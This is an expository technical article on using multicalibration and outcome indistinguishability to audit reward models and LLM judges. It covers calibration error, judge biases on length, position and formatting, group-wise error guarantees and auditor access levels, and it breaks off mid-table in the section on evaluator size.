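# Multicalibration and outcome indistinguishability for auditing reward models and LLM judges

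## Reward models, LLM judges and errors that averages hide

Reward models and LLM judges are AI systems that judge text in place of people. Developers of large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, need to know which of two answers a person would prefer, or whether an answer is correct, far more often than they can ask people. They collect a limited number of human judgments and use a model to predict the rest. They usually check only the predictions' average agreement with people on a test set. A model can do well on average and still err in a consistent direction on long answers, or on questions in Swahili. Multicalibration and outcome indistinguishability, two definitions from learning theory, rule out such errors on many overlapping groups of cases at once. Theorists first proposed multicalibration with demographic groups in mind, but the mathematics does not require the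 groups to consist of people.

### What the evaluators output

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the reward. Engineers usually build one by replacing the final, next-word prediction layer of a pretrained language model with a layer that outputs the reward (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). They train it on human comparisons of responses. In one example, a user asks who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma", another names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that its information may be out of date, and the user prefers the second answer. Training adjusts the reward model so that preferred responses tend to score higher than rejected ones.

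An LLM judge is a language model instructed to evaluate. It typically receives a question, two answers and some criteria, then writes a short explanation and a verdict. The practice spread after *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) reported that strong models agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as human experts agreed with one another. A newer kind of judge, the typed decision model, returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) reports that a typical 2026 LLM judge costs 37 times as much as a typed decision model, so typed decision models may make automated judging much more common. Here, "evaluator" refers to all of these systems.

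In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model in training (the policy) generates responses, a reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the policy towards responses that score well. *RewardBench 2* (2025) describes two further uses of reward models. In rejection sampling, developers generate several responses to each prompt, rank them with a reward model and keep the best as training data. In best-of-N sampling, the responses are ranked the same way when a user asks a question, and the user receives the best one without any change to the policy's weights. LLM judges also rank competing models on benchmarks, and they can replace the human comparisons used to train a reward model. In all of these cases, reward models and judges are used to choose between particular responses, so their errors on particular kinds of response matter even where they cancel out on average.

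### Reading a score as a prediction

To check whether an evaluator is right, we first need to define what it predicts. Let x be a case, meaning a prompt with either one response or two in a given order. Let Y be the human label, which is 1 if, for example, the person prefers the first response or marks the single response correct, and 0 otherwise. The evaluator's output f(x) is then its predicted probability that Y equals 1.

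A typed decision model supplies such a number directly. A reward model does so only for pairs, through the Bradley-Terry formula, the standard model of paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B, given prompt x) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

If response A has a reward of 2 and response B has a reward of 1, the predicted probability that people prefer A is σ(1), or about 0.73. Rewards of 102 and 101 give the same probability. Training on comparisons constrains only the differences between rewards, so adding 100 to every reward, or a different constant for each prompt, would not change the fit to the data. A single reward of 2 is therefore not a probability. The formula does convert the difference between two rewards into a probability, but people may not actually prefer A in 73% of such cases.

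How the label Y is defined also matters, because people disagree. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) found that comparing judges with a single pooled label often makes them appear to match or surpass humans on items where the human raters were divided. It is safer to treat Y as the answer of one rater drawn from a stated population, and f(x) as a prediction of how often such raters would answer 1.

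The signed error on one case is the residual:

residual = Y − f(x).

If the evaluator outputs 0.8, the residual is 0.2 when the label is 1 and −0.8 when it is 0. Neither value proves a mistake, since an event with probability 0.8 fails to happen a fifth of the time. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, point out that we never see the true probability for a case. We see only labels, often just one for a given prompt and response. Any check on an evaluator therefore has to average residuals over many cases, and most of what follows is about which cases to include in the average.

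The most familiar choice is to group cases by the evaluator's own output. Marginal calibration requires that

E[Y | f(x) = v] = v for every value v that the evaluator outputs.

Among 100 cases with output 0.8, about 80 should have the label 1. The expected calibration error (ECE) measures the shortfall. In practice one sorts the outputs into bins and computes

ECE = Σ (share of cases in bin b) × |average Y in b − average f in b|.

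Suppose an evaluator outputs 0.8 on 100 cases, of which 70 have the label 1, and 0.3 on another 100, of which 35 do. The gaps are 0.10 and 0.05, each bin holds half the cases, and the ECE is 0.075. The Brier score is the average squared residual:

Brier = E[(Y − f(x))²].

The Brier score for the same 200 cases is 0.225. Lower is better for both the Brier score and ECE, but an evaluator can have perfect marginal calibration without distinguishing between cases. One that outputs 0.525 on every case, the overall share of 1s, has an ECE of zero but a worse Brier score, 0.249.

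The ECE is also sensitive to small changes in an evaluator's outputs. Gopalan and Hu consider two equally common cases, one always labeled 0 and the other always labeled 1. An evaluator that outputs 0.5 on both has an ECE of zero. If its outputs move slightly toward the correct labels, to 0.499 and 0.501, the exact ECE jumps to 0.499. Binning can hide the jump or reproduce it, depending on whether a bin boundary falls at 0.5. Reported ECE values therefore depend on the choice of bins, sometimes heavily.

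### How a calibrated judge can overrate long answers

Suppose a judge estimates whether people will find an answer acceptable, and it outputs 0.7 on each of 1,000 cases. Half the answers are long and half are short.

| Answers | Cases | Judge's output | Acceptable to people | Average residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 500 | 0.7 | 300 (60%) | −0.1 |
| Short | 500 | 0.7 | 400 (80%) | +0.1 |
| All | 1,000 | 0.7 | 700 (70%) | 0 |

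The judge is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero, but it overrates long answers by ten points on average and underrates short ones by the same amount. Best-of-2 sampling between a long and a short answer would pick at random and give an acceptable result 70% of the time. An evaluator with the correct values would pick the short answer and succeed 80% of the time.

The Brier score includes this error but does not separate it from noise in the labels. It is 0.21 for this judge and 0.20 for one that outputs 0.6 on long answers and 0.8 on short ones. The squared loss is the sum of the squared distance between f(x) and the true probability, here 0.01, and the randomness of the labels, here 0.20. An auditor who sees only 0.21 cannot tell how much of it is noise in human opinion and how much is fixable error.

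Averages hide errors on smaller groups more easily. Suppose an evaluator outputs 0.9 on 10,000 cases, and 200 of them belong to a group where only 60% of labels are 1. If the rate elsewhere is 90.6%, the overall rate is 90%. The evaluator overestimates the group's rate by 30 percentage points, but this error adds less than 0.002 to the Brier score.

In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), a benchmark of riddles from many cultures, individual LLM judges agreed with human annotators on the accuracy of answers at a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.79 to 0.81. The annotators agreed with each other at 0.80, so by this overall measure the judges are as good as people. But agreement varied by community, from 0.65 for Swahili to 0.98 for Belarusian and Catalan. Some of this spread may come from the labels, since agreement among the annotators themselves varied from 0.59 to 1.00. The judges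 were also lenient towards strong models, which are the ones a ranking most needs to get right. Two judges jointly accepted 9.0% of the answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro that humans had rejected.

### Judge bias in 2026

Position bias is the easiest bias to establish because the test needs no human labels. If a judge picks the first answer, and picks the first again after the two answers are swapped, one of its verdicts must be wrong unless the answers are equally good. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) ran this test on eight judges (four Qwen3 models of increasing size and four successive MiniMax releases) using 419 adversarial comparisons. The smallest Qwen3 model changed its verdict in 32.0% of cases, and the MiniMax models in 11.7 to 14.7%. The measured effect of adding innocuous padding also fell, from 0.547 to roughly 0.13. More accurate judges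 were less biased, but the newest MiniMax release still reversed about one verdict in seven. Taking the majority of five votes from the smallest judge raised its accuracy on the same comparisons only from 46.3% to 48.2%, because the votes mostly repeated the same errors.

The order of the answers has little effect on the verdicts of 2026's LLM judges, but it still affects those of typed decision models. Lukassen and colleagues measured how many more verdicts change when the prompt is altered than when the same prompt is sent again. By this measure, swapping the answers changed 37 verdicts in 100 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 for GPT-4o, but only 1 to 6 for five LLM judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. It changed 8 to 24 for the eight typed decision models in the study.

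Length bias used to favour longer answers, but some newer models penalise them. Padding the worse answer hardly changed the verdicts of the five LLM judges of 2026, but padding the better one changed 10 to 19% of verdicts because the judges marked it down. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) found a similar reversal in reward models. It tested how often five reward models scored correct solutions to school mathematics problems above wrong answers, with and without padding in the correct solution. An older model did better with the padding, while several recent ones did worse, apparently because their developers had overcorrected. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that the direction also depends on the model family, with some judges favouring expanded answers and Claude favouring shorter ones.

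Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), however, tested 21 judges in *Reliability without Validity* and found correlations between length and verdict below 0.011 in all of them. This result deserves some weight because it comes from ordinary answer pairs, not artificially padded ones. But a correlation over all pairs is an average, so it could be near zero either because length has no effect or because a penalty for filler on some prompts offsets a reward for completeness on others.

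Length and position are only the best-known cues. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, assembled twelve in four categories:

- superficial quality: length, citations of authority, attractive formatting, assertive wording, agreement with the user, emotional tone and concrete-looking detail;
- context: a claim that most people prefer one answer, or a phrase that makes the second answer look like a considered revision;
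- presentation: the order of the answers;
- diversity: a statement of the writer's gender or race.

For each cue, they measured the share of initially correct judgments that became wrong when it was added. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the most robust of their eleven LLM judges, lost 10.2% of its correct judgments overall, but 22.1% under attractive formatting and 1.7% under concrete-looking detail. Two reward models with similar accuracy on unaltered data, 83.0% and 83.1%, lost 11.4% and 23.3%. These models are older than the five LLM judges of 2026 that Lukassen and colleagues tested, so the percentages may be different for newer models, but similar accuracy on unaltered data probably still doesn't guarantee similar robustness.

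Good calibration doesn't stop a model from being swayed by claims about what other people prefer, either. Lukassen and colleagues tested eight typed decision models on a set of general user questions, and Perplexity Decider tied for the lowest calibration error, 0.07. On the same questions, adding a sentence that claimed most people preferred the worse answer changed 26% of its verdicts.

A bias test of this kind, however, checks whether an output changes when the experimenter thinks it should not, which is different from measuring a residual. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) notes that longer responses are over-represented among the preferred answers in training data and that annotators reward flattery. An evaluator that gives long answers the same advantage that labellers do has an average residual of zero on long answers, whatever its score on a bias benchmark. Forcing it to ignore length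 would make it a worse predictor of Y. The same paper cites experiments in which two methods of suppressing length effects lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled failures on prompts where people wanted the longer answer. If the labellers' preferences are the problem, the remedy is to choose a different Y.

### What an audit could establish

There are too many possible groups to check the average residual on each one. Ten yes-or-no attributes of a case, such as whether the answer is long, contains code or is in English, yield 1,024 combinations. If a group may require, exclude or ignore each attribute, there are 59,049 groups. With 10,000 human labels spread evenly, each of the 1,024 combinations gets about ten, and an average of ten labels has a standard error of around 0.15, which is larger than the judge's error in the table above.

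Checking every possible group is also hopeless because the auditor will always find a violation, whether or not the evaluator has a real flaw. The cases that people happened to label 0 form a group, and any evaluator that gives them positive probabilities overrates them. A rule that uses only the prompt and response cannot depend on the label directly, but nearly every text is unique, so a sufficiently flexible rule can pick out exactly those cases in any finite sample.

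A useful guarantee must cover more than the overall average but not every conceivable group. The auditor must choose the groups in advance, include those where errors would do harm, and leave out enough others that a violation in the sample is evidence of a violation in the population. The question for an audit is which guarantee about all the kinds of prompts we care about can be checked with a finite number of labels and a feasible amount of computation.

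## Being right on every group: multiaccuracy and multicalibration

Once an auditor has listed the groups that matter, they can require an evaluator to be right on all of them in two main ways. Multiaccuracy compares the evaluator's average output on each group with the average human label there. Multicalibration makes the same comparison within every confidence band of every group. Both definitions come from *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017), a paper on algorithmic fairness.

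### From borrowers to prompts

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues start with a bank that predicts whether applicants will repay a loan. If a community is poorer than average, an algorithm that maximizes the bank's returns may focus on other applicants and assign everyone in the community the same low probability of repayment. If that probability equals the community's actual repayment rate, the algorithm is perfectly calibrated on the community, but its creditworthy members still cannot borrow. Checking calibration by race or sex would not reveal the problem.

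Multiaccuracy and multicalibration check many more groups, including groups within a community. These can be any collection of sets that simple rules pick out from the data, such as every combination of four attributes or every small decision tree. The groups may overlap, and none of them has to mention a protected attribute. Both definitions take the labels as given, so they address errors that arise in learning from data, not prejudice in the data itself. *Moment Multicalibration for Uncertainty Estimation* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2020) traces the idea to work by Lehrer in 2001 and by Sandroni and colleagues in 2003 on forecasting sequences of events. That work covers multicalibration as a special case but gives no efficient way to achieve it.

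*Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues, 2024) applies the definitions to language models, treating a prompt and its completion as one case. A case can belong to several groups, such as "mathematics" and "needs high-school knowledge".

### Multiaccuracy: the average on each group

Let G be the group class. Each rule g in G gives 1 for cases inside its group and 0 for cases outside. An evaluator f is multiaccurate on G, with error α, if

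|E[Y − f(x) | g(x) = 1]| ≤ α for every g in G.

When α = 0.02, the evaluator's average output on long answers must be within two percentage points of the share of those answers that people label 1. The same must hold for every other group in the class. *Multiaccuracy* (Kim, Ghorbani and Zou, 2018) also allows a weight between −1 and 1 instead of a yes-or-no rule, so a "group" can give longer answers more weight without a length cutoff.

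A judge can be multiaccurate on a group and still give misleading scores within it. Suppose a judge scores 1,000 answers in Swahili, each with a 70% chance of being acceptable to a human rater, and outputs 0.9 on half of them and 0.5 on the other half. Its average output is 0.7, so its average residual is zero and it is multiaccurate on this group. But about 350 of the 500 answers at each score are acceptable, so the difference between the scores is noise. A developer who keeps only answers scored above 0.8 expects one in ten to be bad but gets about three in ten, and discards 500 answers that are just as good.

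### Multicalibration: the average in each band

Multicalibration rules this out by fixing the evaluator's output as well as the group:

|E[Y − f(x) | g(x) = 1, f(x) = v]| ≤ α for every g in G and every output v.

The judge of Swahili answers has an average residual of −0.2 where it outputs 0.9 and +0.2 where it outputs 0.5, so it fails the condition for any α below 0.2. If G contains only the group of all cases, the condition reduces to marginal calibration.

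Most evaluators rarely output the same number twice, so in practice v stands for a confidence band. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show that rounding to bands of width λ adds at most λ to the error. They also exempt bands that hold very little of a group, which means less than 1% of the group's cases when α and λ are both 0.1.

If the groups were disjoint, a developer could recalibrate the evaluator on each one separately. Okoroafor (2026) notes in *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* that this fails when groups overlap. Suppose that, among answers scored 0.8, people accept 70% of those with code and 90% of the long ones. Separate recalibration would give a long answer with code two different scores, 0.7 and 0.9. The calibration conditions can still all be met at once, because an evaluator that output the true probability for every case would satisfy them. Algorithms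 that correct scores for one group and score band at a time can produce an evaluator that approximately satisfies the conditions, without finding the true probabilities.

### Calibrated multiaccuracy

An auditor could also require multiaccuracy on the groups and marginal calibration over all cases together. Gopalan, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability*, call this calibrated multiaccuracy. It is weaker than multicalibration, as we can see by adding 3,000 answers in other languages to the 1,000 in Swahili:

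| Answers | Judge's output | Cases | Acceptable to people | Average residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 0.9 | 500 | 350 (70%) | −0.20 |
| Swahili | 0.5 | 500 | 350 (70%) | +0.20 |
| Other languages | 0.9 | 1,500 | 1,450 (97%) | +0.07 |
| Other languages | 0.5 | 1,500 | 650 (43%) | −0.07 |
| All | 0.9 | 2,000 | 1,800 (90%) | 0 |
| All | 0.5 | 2,000 | 1,000 (50%) | 0 |

The judge is perfectly calibrated over all 4,000 answers. Its average output is 0.7 both in Swahili and in the other languages, which is correct for each group. It therefore satisfies calibrated multiaccuracy exactly, even though its scores are informative in the other languages and uninformative in Swahili. The two groups' errors cancel within each score band, so only checking each band separately within each group can reveal them.

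Gopalan and colleagues found that, by the best bounds known in 2023, the weaker condition takes about as many steps to achieve as multiaccuracy and far fewer than multicalibration. It is also sufficient for some uses of the predictions.

*Low-Degree Multicalibration* (2022) defines a hierarchy of conditions that runs from multiaccuracy at the bottom to full multicalibration at the top, with further levels in between. One level above multiaccuracy, the auditor also multiplies each residual by the evaluator's output before averaging. For the Swahili answers this gives (0.9 × −0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2) / 2 = −0.04, so the check detects the fault if the tolerance is below 0.04. Some of the fairness and accuracy properties that make multicalibration useful already hold at low levels of the hierarchy, which require far fewer resources.

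### Groups that are not on the list

Multicalibration on a list of groups does not extend to their intersections. Suppose a quarter of all answers fall in each of four cells, and people like long answers when there is code and short ones when there is none. The share of acceptable answers is:

| | Long | Short | Long and short together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| No code | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
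| Code and no code together | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

A judge that outputs 0.7 on everything is perfectly multicalibrated if the group class consists of code, no code, long and short, yet it is wrong by 0.2 on every case. When it has to choose between a long and a short answer to a coding question, it can only pick at random, and it gets an acceptable answer 70% of the time. Anyone who knew the table would pick the long answer, which is acceptable 90% of the time.

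Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, describe the same pattern in a classifier that accepts only black men and white women. If the four combinations of race and sex are equally common, it accepts half of each sex and half of each race, but no black women. They found similar, less extreme violations when they applied standard machine learning methods to real data. Kim and colleagues cite a study of three commercial face recognition systems, each about 90% accurate at identifying gender. The gaps by sex and by skin tone compounded, and accuracy differed by as much as 34% between darker-skinned women and lighter-skinned men.

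The auditor needs to add only one group, "long answers with code", for the constant judge to fail, because its average residual there is 0.2. Any evaluator that is right on average on this group and the four original groups must also be right on average in all four cells. If its average is correct on code as a whole and on long code, then by subtraction it is correct on short code, and the other two cells follow in the same way.

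This works because residuals are additive. Gopalan and colleagues prove more generally that multiaccuracy on a list of groups extends to sums and differences of those groups, with an error that grows with the number of terms. An intersection of two groups is generally not a sum or difference of them, so it must be listed separately. The lists get long but can remain manageable. Ten yes-or-no attributes define 59,049 groups, but only 4,521 of those groups fix at most four attributes.

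The example also shows a limit on what a multicalibrated score can tell a user about one answer. Jung and colleagues observe that someone who belongs to several groups can read a prediction as an average over any of them. A long answer with code belongs to both "long" and "code", and 0.7 is the correct average for each group, but the answer itself has a 0.9 chance of being acceptable.

### Weak guarantees for rare groups

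The definitions above measure error conditional on the group: they average over the group's cases alone. Much of the theory uses a joint error instead, which averages over all cases and counts those outside the group as zero. For multiaccuracy the joint condition is

|E[g(x) (Y − f(x))]| ≤ α for every g in G,

and for multicalibration it is

Σᵥ |E[g(x) · 1{f(x) = v} · (Y − f(x))]| ≤ α for every g in G,

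where 1{f(x) = v} equals 1 if the evaluator outputs v and 0 otherwise. The two kinds of error differ by a factor of the group mass:

joint error = group mass × conditional error.

This factor matters a lot for rare groups. If 1% of cases are in Swahili and the judge overrates them by 0.3 on average, its joint error on Swahili is only 0.003. A joint bound of 0.01 limits the average error to 0.02 on a group with 50% of the cases, to 0.1 on a group with 10%, and to 1 on a group with 1%. The last limit rules nothing out, since no residual can exceed 1. To limit the average error on Swahili to 0.05, the auditor would need a joint bound of 0.0005.

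The squared version that Detommaso and colleagues use also allows larger errors on smaller groups. It limits each group's average squared calibration error to α divided by the group's mass. With α = 0.001, the typical error can be about 0.045 on a group with half of the cases and 0.32 on a group with 1%.

Confidence bands split the groups further. *Communication Complexity of Universal Features* (2026) notes that a mass-weighted multicalibration error averages over the evaluator's outputs and does not bound the error in every band. If a group holds 10% of all cases and its top band holds a tenth of those, the band contains only 1% of all cases, so a joint bound of 0.01 allows any error in it. This is worrying for best-of-N sampling, which draws heavily on the top bands even when those bands are rare in the audit data.

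Hébert-Johnson and colleagues warn that an evaluator could satisfy an absolute error bound without being accurate by spreading its outputs over many values, each with very few cases. A judge with 1,000 equally common outputs would satisfy a joint bound of 0.001 on each value, no matter how wrong it was. Adding the errors over all values, as in the formula above, prevents this.

The sum is computed for one group at a time across all the bands. Swap multicalibration, a stronger condition that Okoroafor also studies, instead uses the sum of the worst group's error in each band. For example, a judge might score ten equally common topics, spread evenly over ten equally large bands, and be wrong by 0.3 on a different topic in each band. Each topic then has a joint error of 0.003, while the swap error is 0.03.

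Stating the error conditionally does not protect rare groups either, because theorists then exclude the smallest ones. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues assume a minimum size for every group, and *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) notes that the formal definition excludes groups below a threshold set by the auditor. Kearns and colleagues explain that an auditor working from a sample has to tolerate both some error and some neglect of small groups. They limit both by bounding the product of a group's mass and its disparity, which is again a joint bound.

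The auditor can, however, make a rare group more common in the audit data. Kim and colleagues suggest that groups that matter may be deliberately over-represented, because their bound on the classification error within a group improves in proportion to the group's share of the data. If the auditor collects labels so that Swahili makes up 20% of the audit data instead of 1%, a joint bound of 0.01 limits the average error on Swahili to 0.05. The guarantee then holds for the audit distribution, and the average error in a band or an overlapping group that mixes languages may be different in ordinary use.

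### When every case is its own group

Adding groups makes the guarantee stronger, up to a limit that no auditor can reach. Suppose every single case x forms a group. Exact multiaccuracy then requires

E[Y | x] − f(x) = 0 for every x,

so f(x) must equal the true probability p*(x) of a label of 1, and multicalibration adds nothing. The joint version leads to nearly the same place if the class contains every possible weighting. We can choose the weight +1 wherever f is too low and −1 wherever it is too high, and the joint condition becomes

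E|p*(x) − f(x)| ≤ α.

The evaluator must be close to the true probability on average over individual cases, with no cancellation.

Kim and colleagues point out that a small sample cannot contain enough information to learn p*(x) for every x. Detommaso and colleagues add that for a fixed prompt and answer, there may be no interesting probability to learn. For example, if Y records whether a proof is valid, p*(x) is 0 or 1, and an evaluator that matched it would have to check every proof correctly.

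Jung and colleagues describe multicalibration as a way to interpolate between this ideal and a single average over everybody. There is disagreement about how close to the ideal one can get in practice. A post signed Jessica on a statistics blog at Columbia University contrasts the theorists' enthusiasm with papers on medical risk prediction. One of these papers treats calibration on every pattern of patient characteristics as utopian and argues that ordinary calibration is enough to avoid harmful decisions. The four cells above give a reason to doubt that it is enough for an evaluator, because the constant judge is calibrated in the ordinary sense and still loses 20 points of accuracy on an easy choice.

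### Calibration without information

A multicalibrated evaluator can also be nearly useless. If the groups are disjoint, say one per language, an evaluator can score every answer with its language's overall rate of acceptable answers and be perfectly multicalibrated on those groups. It then gives good and bad answers in Swahili the same score, much as the bank treated creditworthy and uncreditworthy members of the poor community alike.

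The Brier score separates the two problems. Detommaso and colleagues write it as

Brier = average squared calibration error + average variance of Y among cases with the same output.

The judge that randomly output 0.9 or 0.5 on Swahili answers scores 0.25 on them, of which 0.04 is calibration error and 0.21 is variance. Replacing its outputs with a constant 0.7 removes the calibration error and leaves the variance. On the four cells of code and length, the constant judge also has no calibration error and scores 0.21. An evaluator that output the correct rate for each cell would score 0.17. That improvement comes entirely from lower variance, because the evaluator gives different outputs to cells that the constant judge treats the same.

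A reward model or judge that cannot tell good responses from bad is most likely to pass a multicalibration audit when the auditor defines groups by the prompt alone. For example, an evaluator that ignores the response and outputs the share of acceptable responses for each prompt is perfectly multicalibrated on every group of prompts, even groups of one prompt. But it gives all responses to a prompt the same score, so it cannot choose between them. A pairwise judge can pass even more simply, by always outputting 0.5. If a coin toss decides which answer comes first, people prefer the first answer half the time on any group of prompts, so this judge is perfectly multicalibrated on all of them.

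The remedy is to include groups that depend on the response. Suppose two-thirds of answers to coding questions pass a set of tests, and people accept 95% of those and 20% of the rest, which is 70% overall. An evaluator that outputs 0.7 for every answer has an average residual of zero on the group "coding questions", but +0.25 on "answers that pass the tests" and −0.5 on "answers that fail the tests". Gopalan and Hu note that multicalibration on a rich enough class guarantees good predictions under a loss such as the Brier score.

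## Passing every test in a family: outcome indistinguishability

Multiaccuracy and multicalibration start from a list of groups. An auditor can also start from a list of tests and ask whether any of them shows that the evaluator's probabilities are wrong. *Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) developed this approach. The auditor uses the evaluator's outputs to simulate labels. If a judge outputs 0.7 for a case, for example, the simulated label is 1 with probability 0.7. If the judge's probabilities are right, the simulated labels should look like labels from people. The judge satisfies outcome indistinguishability (OI) if no test in a chosen family can distinguish the simulated labels from the human ones.

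### Comparing human labels with simulated ones

The idea comes from cryptography, which treats a string as random enough if no efficient program can tell it from a truly random one. In OI, each test is a distinguisher A, which receives a case x and a label and outputs 1 (accept) or 0 (reject). Let Ỹ be the simulated label, which equals 1 with probability f(x). For a tolerance ε, OI requires

|Pr[A(x, Y) = 1] − Pr[A(x, Ỹ) = 1]| ≤ ε for every A in the family.

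The cases come from the same distribution on both sides, and only the labels differ. The left-hand side is the distinguisher's advantage.

The judge in the earlier example outputs 0.7 on 500 long answers and 500 short ones, although people accept 60% of the long and 80% of the short. A distinguisher that accepts whenever the answer is long and the label is 1 accepts 300 of the 1,000 cases with human labels and, on average, 350 with simulated labels. Its advantage is 0.05, so the judge fails for any ε below 0.05. A distinguisher that accepts whenever the label is 1 has no advantage, because it accepts 70% of cases with human labels and, on average, 70% with simulated ones.

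The auditor checks only whether a distinguisher's acceptance rate changes when simulated labels replace human ones, so acceptance is not a mark of quality. A distinguisher that ignores the label always has an advantage of zero. A verdict that reverses when two answers swap places therefore does not in itself violate OI.

The definition concerns one case at a time, but small advantages can add up over many cases. Dwork and colleagues show that if distinguishers with query access to the evaluator have an advantage of at most ε/m on one case, then distinguishers of the same size have an advantage of at most ε when they receive m cases together. A limit of 0.001 on single cases becomes 0.1 for 100 cases. For 10,000 cases the limit exceeds 1 and rules nothing out, so an auditor with many labels may well notice an error that OI tolerates.

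### Four levels of access

Passing is stronger evidence when the distinguishers have more access to the predictor. Dwork and colleagues define four increasing levels of access, using the example of a medical board that audits a program for predicting five-year survival. An auditor of an LLM judge could have the same four levels.

With samples only, the auditor sees prompts, answers and one label per answer, but not the judge's outputs. The auditor doesn't know whether the label came from a person or was drawn from the judge's probabilities. The auditor can test whether the share of answers labeled acceptable matches what human labels would give on long answers, answers with code, or any other group defined by the text of the prompt and answer.

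With samples and predictions, the auditor also receives the judge's output on each case. A log of past evaluations with human labels is enough. The auditor can now test whether people accept 90% of the Swahili answers that the judge scored 0.9.

With oracle queries, the auditor can run the judge on other texts while examining a case. They might swap the two answers, remove the formatting or pad one answer, then use the results in the test. For example, a distinguisher can accept if swapping the answers reverses the judge's preference and the label is 1. This tests the judge's probabilities on the cases where its preference depends on the order of the answers, a group that would be hard to define from the text alone. Ordinary API access is enough to run these queries.

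An auditor with code access has the judge's weights and the program that runs them. They could record the network's internal activity on each case and test whether the average residual is zero wherever a given feature is active. This requires an open-weight model or the developer's cooperation.

Each level includes the tests of the levels before it. Oracle queries add power only when the auditor chooses them after seeing the case. Dwork and colleagues show that if an auditor probes the judge beforehand, condenses the findings into t bits of notes and then loses access, a larger family of distinguishers can do everything the auditor can still do, using only samples and predictions. The larger family contains one copy of the original distinguishers for each of the 2^t possible notes. For example, if the auditor notes that the judge overrates answers with headings, the larger family already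 contains a test for such answers. Probing beforehand still helps in practice, because it lets the auditor decide which tests to run.

Dwork and colleagues use these levels to argue that auditors of the risk scores often used in United States courts should at least be able to query the algorithm, because historical predictions support only weaker tests. The same argument applies when a vendor gives an auditor only a log of an LLM judge's past scores. However, the proof that queries add power uses labels constructed for the purpose, from the problem of counting fully connected groups of points in a network, so it doesn't show how much an auditor of a real LLM judge would miss without queries.

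### Why tests amount to groups

The first two levels are multiaccuracy and multicalibration in another form. To see this, let p*(x) be the true probability that a person gives case x the label 1. With a human label, the distinguisher accepts x with probability

p*(x) · A(x, 1) + (1 − p*(x)) · A(x, 0).

With a simulated label, f(x) takes the place of p*(x). Subtracting one from the other and averaging over cases gives

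advantage = |E[w(x) (Y − f(x))]|, where w(x) = A(x, 1) − A(x, 0).

Every distinguisher's advantage is a weighted average of residuals. The weight w(x) is 1 where the distinguisher accepts only the label 1, −1 where it accepts only the label 0, and 0 where the label makes no difference.

Now take a group g and let the distinguisher accept when x is in the group and the label is 1. Then w(x) = g(x), and OI requires

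|E[g(x) (Y − f(x))]| ≤ ε,

which is the joint form of multiaccuracy. The translation also works in reverse. Any distinguisher defines two groups, the cases it accepts when the label is 1 and the cases it accepts when the label is 0, and w is the difference between their membership rules. If the evaluator's joint error is at most ε/2 on both groups, the distinguisher's advantage is at most ε. Checking whether a case belongs to one of these groups takes about as much computation as running the distinguisher, so simple tests correspond to simple groups.

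When the distinguisher also receives f(x), the weight can depend on the evaluator's output. In the earlier example, 1,000 of the 4,000 answers were in Swahili, and the judge scored each of these 0.9 or 0.5 at random, although people accept 70% at either score. A samples-only distinguisher that accepts Swahili answers with the label 1 accepts 700 of the 4,000 cases whether the labels are human or simulated. A distinguisher that also receives the score, and accepts only Swahili answers with the score 0.9 and the label 1, accepts 350 cases with human labels and about 450 with simulated ones, an advantage of 0.025. This is the share of cases with that language and score, 0.125, multiplied by the judge's error of 0.2 on them.

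A single distinguisher can also combine the errors from all of a group's bands. For example, one that accepts Swahili answers with score 0.9 and label 0, or score 0.5 and label 1, accepts 500 cases with human labels and about 300 with simulated ones, an advantage of 0.05. This advantage equals the sum over bands in the joint definition of multicalibration. If the family contains such a distinguisher for every group and every way of assigning the two labels to bands, then OI at this level and joint multicalibration are the same condition with the same error.

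Marginal calibration is also a form of outcome indistinguishability. Gopalan and Hu show that an evaluator is perfectly calibrated if and only if the pair of output and human label has the same distribution as the pair of output and simulated label, so no test that receives the output and the label, but not the case, can distinguish human labels from simulated ones. Calibrated multiaccuracy adds tests that receive the case and the label, but not the output. Of the three, only multicalibration requires the evaluator to pass tests that use the case and the output together.

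These equivalences hold for joint errors, so rare groups still need a very small ε. Dwork and colleagues divide the outputs into m bands, exempt the smallest ones, and show that an ε of α²γ/m is enough to limit the error to α in every other band of a group with mass γ. For an error of 0.1 on a language that makes up 1% of cases, with ten bands, this formula gives an ε of 0.00001, which means that no distinguisher's acceptance rate may change by more than one case in 100,000.

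### How large an evaluator has to be to pass

Dwork and colleagues also prove that a passing evaluator always exists, however complicated the human judgments are, and bound its size. The algorithm that constructs it starts with an output of 0.5 on every case. Whenever some distinguisher has an advantage above ε, the algorithm adds a multiple of that distinguisher's weight w(x) to the output. Each correction reduces the average squared distance between f(x) and p*(x) by at least 3ε²/4. That distance is at most 1/4 at the start, so the algorithm makes at most 1/(3ε²) corrections, or 33 when ε is 0.1.

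The size of the final evaluator depends on how much each correction adds. Size is the number of elementary logic gates in a circuit that computes the output. Let s be the size of the largest distinguisher, q the number of oracle queries it may make, and d the number of bits that describe a case.

| Auditor's access | Size of an evaluator that passes |
|---|---|
| Samples only | O(s/ε²) |
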